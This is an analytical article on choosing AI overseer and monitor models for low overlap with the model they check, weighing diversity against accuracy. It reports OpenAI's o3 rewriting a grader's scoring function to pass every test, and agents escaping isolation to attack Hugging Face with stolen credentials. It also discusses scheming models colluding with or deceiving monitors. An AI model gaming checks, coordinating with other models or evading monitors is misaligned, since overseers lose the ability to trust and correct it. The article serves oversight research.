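# Selecting overseer models for low overlap with the model being overseen

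## What it means to choose an overseer by overlap

AI oversight is the use of one AI model to check or teach another. Developers rely on it because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because AI systems now produce more text, code and logged actions than people can read. The checking model is the overseer, and the model whose outputs or actions it checks is the overseen model. One proposal is to choose the overseer by overlap, meaning how much the two models have in common in their origins, their internal processing of text, and the mistakes they make. An overseer that makes the same mistake as the overseen model will agree with it and so won't flag the mistake.

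### What overseers do

An overseer works as a judge when it scores a model's answers or compares them with another model's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a range of models write free-form answers to 8,707 hard problem-solving questions, then asked nine judge models to mark each answer right or wrong. The judges had no answer key, so a judge that would have made the same mistake as the model it was grading had little basis for detecting it.

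Code review is a more everyday example. In April 2026, GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its Copilot command-line assistant, which uses a language model to plan and write software. When one of Anthropic's Claude models does the writing, one of OpenAI's GPT models reviews the plan, code or tests and returns a short list of concerns. In one project, Rubber Duck found a loop that overwrote the same dictionary key on every pass, which dropped three of four search-filter categories from every query without an error message. In another, it found that new code had stopped writing a database entry that three other files still read. A month later, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing, with Claude reviewing GPT's work.

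A monitor watches what a deployed model does and flags bad actions, either as they happen or afterwards from the logs. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a monitor is typically one frontier AI agent that reads another's actions and the reasoning text in which that agent plans them. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a case in which AI auditors caught a model cheating. OpenAI's o3 had to build a system to solve a programming-contest problem in Rust. o3 found that it shared a software library with the grader, and it rewrote the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. Every AI auditor that Hall and Thompson ran over the logs flagged this as cheating, including OpenAI's own models and models from Anthropic and Google.

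An overseer can also act earlier, by labeling the data that developers use to train another model. Goel and colleagues studied this in weak-to-strong generalization, where a smaller model annotates the data and a larger model learns from the annotations, ideally becoming better than its teacher. An overseer in this role doesn't catch errors, and its own mistakes pass into the training data. Its value depends on whether it gets some things right that the student gets wrong.

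### Families, representations and similarity

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture, training data or a common ancestor, such as Claude, GPT, Llama or Qwen. Models from different developers can also be closely related. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek built several small models on published Qwen and Llama models and released them under the name DeepSeek-R1. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) put these models into separate groups because their training histories differ from those of the developer families. A user who assumes that models from different companies are unrelated may choose one of them to check a Qwen model and end up with that model's direct descendant.

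A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. Two models have high representational similarity when they represent the same inputs in a similar way. For example, if one model's lists for two sentences are close together and far from its list for a third, so are the other model's. Researchers measure this similarity in several ways, including CKA and SVCCA.

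Functional similarity is how alike two models' outputs are and, in particular, the extent to which they make the same mistakes. Equally accurate models can differ in this respect. As Goel and colleagues point out, two models that each get half of a set of questions right may fail on entirely different halves. Functional similarity is also easier to measure than similarity between representations, because anyone who can put questions to two models can compare their answers. Comparing representations requires access to the models' internals, which the developers of closed models do not give.

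### Shared ancestry, shared representations, shared mistakes

These give three kinds of overlap, and a pair of models can have one without the others.

Shared ancestry means inherited weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new data, produces a child of the original. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, count two models as related only if they share a weight ancestor. By that test, a model trained from fresh weights to imitate another is unrelated to it, even if it reproduces the other's answers perfectly. A model's children can also inherit its weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites earlier evidence on adversarial prompts, texts that an attacker optimizes to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimized on a base model worked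 better against its fine-tuned children than prompts optimized on unrelated models did.

But models can be similar without a common ancestor. Wu and colleagues gave 32 models the same 250 short prompts and compared the words that each model's late layers ranked as the most likely continuations. After a correction for shared vocabulary, average similarity was 0.35 for models with the same training data but no shared weights, 0.33 for fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.17 for pairs with no documented relationship. Each of the two higher averages comes from only three pairs, so their gap from 0.17 is more informative than the small difference between them. Models from Cerebras were also much more similar to models from Pythia, a separate project, than unrelated pairs were, and both groups were trained on the same public text collection. An overseer from another company may therefore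 have been trained on much of the same text as the model it oversees. Wu and colleagues compared likely words and did not count mistakes, so their results don't show whether the two models would also fail in the same places.

A model's ancestry can be hard to look up. On Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open models, the field that names a model's parent is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that over 60% of the models there have no documented parent.

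The link between representations and mistakes is less settled. Goel and colleagues use similar mistakes as a proxy for similar internal mechanisms, borrowing an argument from research on image classifiers that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that two models can reach the same output through different internal processes. An overseer could therefore have quite different representations from the model it oversees and still make all the same mistakes.

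### A count of 1,000 false claims

Suppose the overseen model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims as true, and the overseer also wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. If the overseer's errors are independent of the overseen model's, it misses 10 of those 100 errors and catches 90. If it makes all the same mistakes, it misses all 100. A test of accuracy on these claims would not tell the two overseers apart, because they have the same error rate, but the second lets through ten times as many of the overseen model's errors.

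Gorbett and colleagues call each of these misses a false agreement, because both models accept the same false claim. Its frequency depends only on the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors. The same calculation applies to better overseers.

| Share of false claims the overseer accepts | Misses out of 100, errors independent | Misses out of 100, all its errors shared |
|---|---|---|
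| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 50 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 |

An overseer with a 5% error rate makes half as many errors as one with 10%, but if it shares all its errors with the model being overseen, it misses 50 claims, while an independent overseer at 10% misses 10. An overseer with a 1% error rate misses no more than the independent one at 10%, even with complete overlap. The choice therefore depends on both accuracy and overlap, and how much each matters depends on where real pairs of models fall between independence and complete overlap.

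The count simplifies real oversight in two ways. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, and they warn that errors may correlate more when the overseer reads something the overseen model wrote. The count also leaves out false alarms. An overseer that rejected every claim would miss nothing but be useless. Hall and Thompson found that the harder they tried to catch every real problem, the more false alarms they had to sift through.

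### Shared error, leniency and coordination

An overseer can also let a fault pass without sharing it. In an innocent shared error, the overseer has the same gap as the overseen model and does not detect the fault. A lenient overseer can detect the fault but describes it too mildly or scores the output too high. The best-known form of leniency is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models. In deliberate coordination, the overseer would detect the fault and conceal it to help the other model. All three can look like a clean result from outside.

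The nonprofit evaluator METR ran into this difficulty during an investigation in the summer of 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work in isolation during a test, found a way to exchange messages and attacked Hugging Face together. METR sent a small team to investigate. The team had more than a thousand very long transcripts to get through and gave much of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were running the same model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) distinguishes between the possible failures of these AI analysts.

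Some were plain errors, as when one analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft figure and the team did not notice for some time. Others were charitable readings. One of the attacking agents had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocuous description. The analyst that wrote up the episode did not say outright that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the attacking agents' message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compared this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job. METR noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

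The charitable readings are not clearly due to the models being related. Most of the attackers ran a different OpenAI model, and a model from another developer might have taken the transcripts at face value too. Still, it matters which failure is involved. METR's team got somewhat better results by changing the instructions, which is some reason to think that a stricter prompt can reduce leniency. It should do less for shared errors, because it does not supply knowledge that the overseer lacks. Coordination is harder to test for than leniency or shared errors, because a model that hid faults only on some occasions could score well on an ordinary accuracy test.

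### Three views of the choice

Some people would choose an overseer as different as possible from the overseen model, because it will make different mistakes. Others would choose the most accurate model, whatever its family, because a model that makes few mistakes can have few in common with the overseen model. Still others would choose a model similar to the overseen one, because a similar model may be better at interpreting its outputs and internal workings.

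GitHub holds the first view. Its *About the rubber duck agent* says it uses a different model as the critic because that model is "less likely to share the same blind spots". Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* makes the same case for AI systems in general, arguing that models with a common training heritage can be wrong together, which looks to a human operator like several reviewers confirming a result. GitHub reports that on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult coding problems, adding a GPT reviewer to a mid-sized Claude model closed 74.7% of the gap between it and a larger Claude model working alone. But GitHub published no comparison with a second Claude as the reviewer, so some or all of the gain may come from having a reviewer at all.

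Gorbett and colleagues argue for accuracy. In their results, error correlation accounts for only part of false agreement, and a more diverse overseer may have less correlated errors but make more of them.

The case for choosing an overseer similar to the model it oversees draws on the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model can report on its own internal workings better than another model can. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack often seemed to understand one another's messages at once, even messages that looked too terse to make sense of. It suggests that they may have shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models, but this is a guess about an anecdote. Developers often use similar overseers anyway. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors, now the main oversight of agents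 inside AI companies, are often built from the developers' own internal models.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Measuring the similarity between two models' representations helps in choosing an overseer only if it predicts which mistakes they share. If strong models mostly fail on the same questions, there may be no dissimilar overseer that is also good enough for the job. Switching to a different model family is worth a loss of accuracy only if it reduces the number of missed errors, not just the correlation between the models' mistakes. A similar overseer may understand the model better but judge it too leniently, which could cancel the benefit. Hall and Thompson list as an open question whether a model can faithfully audit another from the same company. Whoever chooses the overseer usually lacks the correct answers, so they can't simply count the mistakes that two models share.

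## The case for an overseer unlike the model it checks

The argument for an unlike overseer predates language models and comes from research on ensembles, which combine several models' answers into one. An ensemble does better than its members only if they make different mistakes, and the same reasoning applies when one model checks another.

### Why disagreement helps

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, start from the observation that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They then work out what disagreement is worth when several models each predict a number and the user averages the predictions. Researchers call their formula the ambiguity decomposition:

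(f − V̄)² = Σ wᵢ(f − Vᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ(Vᵢ − V̄)²

Here f is the true value, Vᵢ is the prediction of model i, and V̄ is the weighted average prediction, with weights wᵢ that add up to one. The left side is the squared error of the average. The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the individual models. The second is the spread of their predictions around the average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity.

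The proof starts by writing a prediction's distance from the average, Vᵢ − V̄, as (Vᵢ − f) + (f − V̄). Squaring this and averaging over the models gives the mean individual squared error, plus the squared error of the average, plus a cross term. Because the weights add up to one, the cross term is minus twice the squared error of the average. The spread is therefore the mean individual squared error minus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the formula.

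Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, with a mean of 6.5. The average prediction is 10.5 and each model is 2.5 away from it, so the spread is 6.25. The squared error of the average is 6.5 minus 6.25, or 0.25. Other pairs do less well:

| Predictions (true value 10) | Mean individual squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
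| 8 and 13 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 and 13 | 6.5 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| 5 and 13 | 17 | 16 | 1 |

The models that predict 12 and 13 are as accurate as the ones that predict 8 and 13, but both guess too high, so averaging barely helps. The models that predict 5 and 13 disagree the most, yet their average is worse than that of 8 and 13 because one of them is so far off. Krogh and Vedelsby write, "We want the networks to disagree!", but they add that the individual errors must not grow in the process.

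An overseer accepts or objects to the overseen model's answer rather than averaging it with its own, so the formula does not give the number of errors it will miss. But the spread still can't exceed the mean individual squared error, so when two models disagree widely, at least one of them must be badly wrong. When they agree, they may both be right or both be wrong in the same way, like the models that predicted 12 and 13. An overseer's objection is therefore informative even if nobody knows the right answer, but its approval means little if it tends to err in the same direction as the model it checks.

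### Measuring diversity

Right-or-wrong verdicts are harder to analyze than numbers. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of diversity among classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. One is the correlation between two classifiers' errors. Another is the share of items that exactly one of the two gets right. A third, the double-fault measure, is the share that both get wrong, and it is the closest of the ten to what matters in oversight.

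A high diversity score does not guarantee a good team of classifiers. Kuncheva and Whitaker give the example of three classifiers, two of which are always right and one always wrong. Their majority vote is always right, and a measure based on how evenly the votes split gives the highest possible diversity. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the majority vote always wrong but leaves the diversity score unchanged.

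Kuncheva and Whitaker then tested whether more diverse teams gain more from voting. In simulated teams whose members were about equally accurate and equally dependent on one another, all ten diversity measures tracked the gain over the best member almost perfectly, with rank correlations from 0.94 to 0.99 in absolute value. The relationship weakened when the dependence could vary from pair to pair. Across all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that each get exactly 18 of 30 items right, most of the correlations fell to about 0.5. In one of these teams the errors were slightly negatively correlated, which counts as high diversity, yet the majority vote got only 17 items right, one fewer than each member alone.

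The relationship nearly disappeared on real data. The largest test used 14,700 teams of three classifiers that labeled breast tumors as benign or malignant, and no measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the gain from majority voting. In further tests with teams of nine, the average correlation between diversity and accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.30. The double-fault measure sometimes had a much stronger correlation, reaching −0.95 for neural networks that classified speech sounds. Some of that correlation is expected, since less accurate classifiers usually have more errors in common.

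Kuncheva and Whitaker conclude that building diverse teams of classifiers is well motivated in general, but that nobody had yet found a useful way to measure diversity. They studied small teams that decided by voting, and overseers usually don't vote. Still, their results are a reason to count the errors an overseer shares with the model it checks, where possible, rather than rely on a general score of how different the two are.

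### Programs that failed together

Software engineers had already tried to make programs' errors independent by developing the programs separately. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Some systems use only two versions and compare their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a Swedish railway system that stopped the trains by turning the signals red when its two programs gave different results. This comparison could not detect an error if both programs made the same mistake.

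The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. To test whether they do, Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Nine versions came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine, and the students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared each version's 241 results per test with those of a reference program.

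Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 of the million tests, and one Irvine program failed on all 323 of those tests, although it failed on only 936 overall. If their failures had been independent, these two programs would probably never have failed on the same test.

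Some of the shared faults were mistakes about mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer works with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing removes one-off slips and leaves common misconceptions. Either explanation could apply to language models, which developers also test and correct before release.

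A second version could still be useful despite the experiment's results. Of roughly 16,500 tests on which any program failed, about 15,200 had only one failing program, although a single poor program produced about half of the failures. Two programs that failed on the same test may also have given different wrong answers, which a comparison would have exposed. Knight and Leveson conclude only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and they warn that the result comes from one small program. Some supporters of the method criticized the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The approach went out of favor outside safety-critical systems partly because of its cost. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying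 it again now that language models can write many versions cheaply.

### Which differences in training matter

If separate development isn't enough, we need to know what kind of difference makes models' errors less alike. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) studied this with 82 image classifiers. Earlier research had compared classifiers that had mostly learned in similar ways from similar data. It found that accurate classifiers rarely failed on images that weaker ones got right, which suggested that a weaker model had little to add.

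The three researchers compared a standard classifier, ResNet-50, with models that differed from it to increasing degrees. The most similar models differed only in their random starting point. Others had different training settings, a different architecture or a different training objective, and the least similar were trained on different large datasets. To limit the effect of differences in accuracy, the main comparison used only models that classified 74% to 78% of the test images correctly. The share of images that only one model in a pair classified correctly grew at each step, so the errors overlapped least when the training data differed.

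ResNet-50 was 76.5% accurate, and ALIGN, which was trained on different data with a different objective, was 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Combining models worked well because the more confident one was often right when they disagreed.

This supports choosing an overseer with different training data and a different training objective. A different developer is a weaker guide, because rival companies' language models can share much of their training text. Models that do are more like two image models with different architectures than like ResNet-50 and ALIGN. The study shows that training differences can make errors less alike, but it is five years old and includes no language models, so it doesn't show that today's model families differ enough.

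### Monitors from other companies

Two posts on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, apply this reasoning to AI companies. *The Case for Mixed Deployment* (2025) imagines a company with several models, any of which might be scheming, meaning it pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. If the company runs many copies of its most trusted model, either all of them are scheming or none are. A mixture of models is more likely to include at least one honest model that can expose the others, for example by pointing out a backdoor in code they described as safe.

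The post recommends cross-lab monitoring, in which a company does its main work with its own model and has other companies' models watch the safety-critical parts. It argues that models from different labs "likely have less correlated failure modes than models from the same lab", but gives no data. The companies would need new security arrangements, such as secure servers run by a third party. One commenter objected that labs' models are not equally capable, and that if a company's own model is much smarter than all the others, another copy of it may be the better monitor.

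Another LessWrong commenter would require outside monitors in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. At a minimum, the company could run an openly available model on its own hardware, so that it doesn't have to send confidential work to a competitor. The commenter cites, among other reasons, experiments on subliminal learning, in which related models pass on traits through data that looks meaningless to people. In reply, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supported diverse monitors in general but doubted that they add much when the company already trusts the monitor.

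A follow-up, *Ensuring Safety in Mixed Deployment* (February 2026), replaces the first post and works out when mixing models makes things worse. In its simplified model, the training that all the models share produces schemers with probability p. Each model then departs from that shared outcome with probability ε, so at ε = 0 they all behave alike, and a higher ε means more diversity. If a share x of the models is scheming, the probability of catastrophe is c·x^η, where c is the danger when all of them scheme. With many models, the overall risk is:

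p·c·(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)·c·ε^η

The exponent η determines how dangerous a minority of schemers is. At η = 1 the danger is proportional to their share, while at η = 2 halving their share cuts the danger to a quarter. The table gives the danger for p = 20% and c = 1.

| Chance that a model departs from the shared outcome (ε) | Risk when η = 2 | Risk when η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 17% | 26% |
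| 20% | 16% | 32% |
| 30% | 17% | 38% |

When η = 2, some diversity reduces the risk, but adding more beyond 20% raises it. When η = 1, any diversity raises the risk, because the shared training is probably sound and most departures from it produce schemers. According to the post, the danger probably grows faster than the share of schemers, mainly because one honest model could reveal so much, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

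Diversity is easier to justify when the second model serves only as an overseer. A commenter on the first post argued that if the working model is honest, a dishonest monitor can't easily do much harm. If the working model is dishonest, an honest monitor will try to catch it. If both are dishonest, they may still find it harder to work together when their goals differ.

These posts are mainly about deliberate coordination, while the ensemble research is about unintentional errors. Two models that fail on different questions could still both be scheming. The follow-up suggests several ways to estimate that risk, including how similarly the models behave, how similar their internal representations are, and what fraction of their training steps they shared before they diverged. It does not test whether any of these predicts joint scheming. Diversity also does not always require another company's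 model. *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control* reports that diverse groups of monitors, all built from GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts and fine-tuning, detected bad code better than single monitors.

### What the case depends on

The case for an outside overseer first requires that models from different families make different mistakes. This can happen, as the image classifiers show, but the 27 programs show that separate development does not ensure it. Goel and colleagues tested this directly in language models by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. They found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable, which weakens the case for an outside overseer when the models are strongest.

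The difference also has to be large enough to matter. Suppose an overseer from the same family misses 60 of the overseen model's 100 errors, and an equally accurate overseer from another family misses 55. The second overseer has less overlap with the model, but catching five more errors may not be worth the cost of bringing in another company. Testing this requires overseers of similar accuracy, some from the same family and some from another, checking the same errors. GitHub's figures for Rubber Duck don't include that comparison.

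Finally, the outside model has to be accurate enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that even a much weaker model can help. Adding a version of CLIP that was 63.3% accurate to a ResNet-50 that was 76.2% accurate raised accuracy to 77.7%. But their ensemble could follow whichever model was more confident. An overseer that is wrong on more than a third of cases would raise many false objections that somebody would have to review. Gorbett and colleagues' work on false agreement tests this premise most directly, because it separates misses due to the overseer's own error rate from those due to correlated errors.

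## The case for the most accurate overseer, whatever its family

An overseer misses an error only when it makes one itself. A model that accepted no false claims would catch every false claim the overseen model accepted, even if the two were otherwise nearly identical. On this view, the best overseer is the model that makes the fewest mistakes, and model family matters only when two candidates are about equally accurate.

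### How error rates and correlation combine

Gorbett and colleagues work out exactly how often two models accept the same false claim. For a set of false claims, let E₁ be 1 when the overseen model accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and let E₂ be the same for the overseer. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are p₁ and p₂, the two models' error rates on these claims. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

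The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or FA − p₁p₂. Their correlation, r, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Something that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Rearranging gives:

FA = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds. A less similar overseer reduces only the second term, while a more accurate one reduces both, as long as r is positive and doesn't rise, and the overseer accepts fewer than half of the false claims.

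### What the error rates guarantee

The two error rates limit false agreement even if nobody knows the correlation. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The upper bound holds because two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong. An overseer that accepts 1% of false claims therefore keeps false agreement at or below 1%, however much it has in common with the overseen model. This is a strong argument for choosing an overseer by accuracy, since choosing one from a different family doesn't guarantee such a limit.

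The lower bound matters when both models accept false claims very often. If one accepts 60% of them and the other 70%, their acceptances must overlap on at least 30% of the claims. This happened when Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models whether claims were true. In just over half of the comparisons, the two error rates added up to more than 100%, because the models tended to say yes. On average, both models in a pair accepted the same 30.2% of the false claims. With a stricter cutoff for what counted as a yes, that share fell to 13.3%.

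The stricter cutoff that brings this improvement also rejects more true claims. Still, the improvement shows that "accuracy" has to mean accuracy on false claims in particular. A model that accepts claims too readily does well on true ones, so its overall accuracy can be high even if it accepts many false ones.

### Four overseers compared

The table compares four possible overseers for a hypothetical model that accepts 10% of false claims. It uses the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. The last two columns break down the number of errors the overseer misses out of every 100 the overseen model makes.

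| Overseer | Error rate (p₂) | Correlation (r) | False agreement | Misses if errors were independent | Misses added by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 10 | 32 |
| Other family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 10 | 23 |
| Other family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% | 15 | 28 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% | 5 | 24 |

At equal accuracy, the overseer from another family misses fewer errors than the one from the same family, 33 instead of 42. That advantage disappears if the error rate of the overseer from another family rises to just under 15%. An overseer from the same family with half the error rate does best, missing 29. Halving the error rate reduces the misses due to correlation from 32 to 24, almost as much as changing families does, and also halves the other misses.

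Correlation still causes most of the misses in all four rows, and its relative importance grows as models improve. When two equally accurate models make very few errors, the first term becomes negligible, and the share of errors that the overseer misses approaches r. With error rates of 1% each, the overseer misses about 37 of every 100 errors at r = 0.36 and 27 at r = 0.26. Greater accuracy reduces the total number of undetected errors, but differences in correlation still matter.

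The example assumes that the correlation stays the same when the overseer's accuracy changes, which can't always be true. An overseer with a 1% error rate can have a correlation of at most 0.30 with a model that has a 10% error rate, because even if the model shares all of the overseer's errors, it makes many others. In practice, the correlation could rise with accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they come from different providers. If r rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for the overseer with a 5% error rate, that overseer would do no better than the one from another family with a 10% error rate.

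The example also depends on the same family including a model with half the error rate. A developer overseeing its own best model may not have one. The most accurate overseer available could then be a competitor's model, and both approaches would lead to the same choice.

### Accuracy and correlation in real pairs

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether false agreement falls because models become more accurate or because their errors become less alike. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a claim is true. Switching from answers to probes reduced average false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of this improvement came from accuracy, since the part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

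The comparison favored the probes, because the researchers trained them on correct labels but didn't train the models that way to answer. That may explain why the probes were more accurate, but it doesn't change the finding that two readers can have much less false agreement without their errors becoming less correlated.

Choosing models for low correlation alone can also let more false claims through. On Geometry of Truth, a dataset of short factual statements such as comparisons of two numbers, 4.9% of false claims got past both models in the pair with the least correlated errors, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs did worse because they contained weaker models.

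These gaps overstate the harm of choosing models for their low correlation. The best pair had the lowest false agreement of 105 pairs, and the researchers could identify it only because they had the correct answers. The average pair had 4.0% false agreement on Geometry of Truth and 11.4% on BoolQ, so choosing the least correlated pair was only slightly worse than choosing at random. The test also allowed both models to be chosen, whereas in real oversight the overseen model is fixed, so a weak overseer raises only one of the two error rates. Gorbett and colleagues recommend measuring both accuracy and shared errors on data similar to what the overseer will check.

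### When diversity makes ensembles worse

Research on ensembles had already found cases where accuracy matters more than disagreement. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four networks each. They varied how much the training rewarded or penalized disagreement between the networks.

Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, as the older theory predicts. But it worsened 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. Penalizing disagreement did little harm to large networks, with 74% of 149 ensembles doing as well as before or better.

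This happens because large classifiers are usually confident and right. If four networks all give the correct label a probability near 100%, they can disagree more only if at least one gives it a lower probability. Rewarding disagreement would be harmless if it affected only the images the networks get wrong, but the training method can't identify those in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images on which the networks had come to disagree more. Small networks have more errors and uncertain predictions to improve, so they gain more from disagreement. Large networks that predict numbers can also gain, because one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, as in Krogh and Vedelsby's formula.

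Oversight could have a similar problem. When the overseer disagrees with a correct answer from the overseen model, it raises a false alarm. An overseer that differs from the overseen model mainly on such answers would create more work for reviewers without catching many more errors.

Abe and colleagues then looked at diversity that doesn't make the individual networks worse. They built over 1,000 ensembles from a pool of independently trained networks, some ensembles using a single architecture and others mixing several. When the members were equally good on average, mixed ensembles did slightly better. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though those networks made nearly identical predictions.

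This is evidence against giving up much accuracy for a different architecture. It is weaker evidence against using a model with different training data, the kind of difference that helped most in Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' study. Abe and colleagues list extra training data among the exceptions where earlier researchers had reported larger gains from diversity.

### Redwood's reply on outside monitors

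In *cam's shortform*, LessWrong user cam proposed requiring outside monitors in safety cases. A member of Redwood Research replied, supporting the use of outside monitors if companies could solve the security and logistical problems. The reply also favored several kinds of mixing for untrusted monitoring, in which the monitor might itself be scheming.

The writer expected less benefit from mixing trusted monitors because a company can train one monitor on varied data, and that monitor would probably do about as well as several different models trained on the same data. The writer cited machine learning competitions on Kaggle, where the strength of the underlying model usually matters more than combining models. Combining them brings modest gains and makes the system expensive to run.

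Competition results are only a loose guide to monitoring AI agents. The cost argument also applies to running several monitors at once, but not to replacing a company's own monitor with an equally good one from another company, which need not cost more to run.

Some newer evidence is more favorable to mixing models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, reports in *All Monitoring Papers* that averaging the scores of models from several providers consistently beats running one model several times. It also found that the average of two cheap models often beats a single run of an expensive one. Part of the second result may come from having two scores instead of one, but the first shows that different models add something that repeated runs do not. Apollo found that Anthropic's models in particular give very similar judgments, though some of that similarity could come from being right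 about the same cases.

A company could also try to make up for a weak overseer by changing how the overseer works. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five monitoring strategies across five models. GPT-5 needed no special strategy. GPT-4o's AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose by 0.31 when it judged a debate about an agent's actions without seeing the record of those actions. The weaker GPT-4o-mini improved less with any strategy. But Apollo found that small judges became substantially better when they could reason at length before answering. A different procedure can therefore improve a weak overseer, but may not make the overseer as good as a stronger model.

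### Accuracy on the errors that matter

People who favor an overseer unlike the overseen model can answer that an ordinary accuracy test measures performance on the wrong items. The overseer's job is to catch the overseen model's errors, and the overseer may be wrong much more often on the items that model gets wrong than it is on average.

The four-overseer example shows this effect. Out of 1,000 false claims, the overseer with a 5% error rate accepts 50. About 29 of those are among the 100 that the overseen model also accepts.

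| Overseer | Error rate on all 1,000 false claims | On the 900 the overseen model rejects | On the 100 it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 2.4% | 29% |
| Other family | 10% | 7.4% | 33% |

The more accurate overseer makes about a third as many errors as the other on claims that the overseen model handles correctly, but their error rates are much closer, at 29% and 33%, on claims that the overseen model gets wrong. A test made up mostly of easy claims would therefore exaggerate the more accurate overseer's advantage in catching the overseen model's mistakes.

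The problem is worse when failures are rare. If the overseen model fails on one in 1,000 items, a 10,000-item test contains about ten failures, too few to distinguish an overseer that misses 29% from one that misses 33%. Either overseer could also have an excellent overall score and still miss most of the ten.

Choosing the most accurate overseer could even make this harder to notice, because Goel and colleagues found that models tend to share more mistakes as they become more capable. But an overseer from another family may not solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors concentrate on claims that are hard for every model, such as popular misconceptions. If so, that overseer would often accept those claims too.

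## The case for an overseer close to the model it checks

An overseer that marks answers right or wrong needs to know the subject. One that looks for misconduct also needs to work out why a model acted as it did, since a model might delete a file by mistake or to hide something. People who favor a closely related overseer expect it to understand the overseen model better than a less similar one could, and they think this can outweigh the drawback of the mistakes they share.

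### Privileged access

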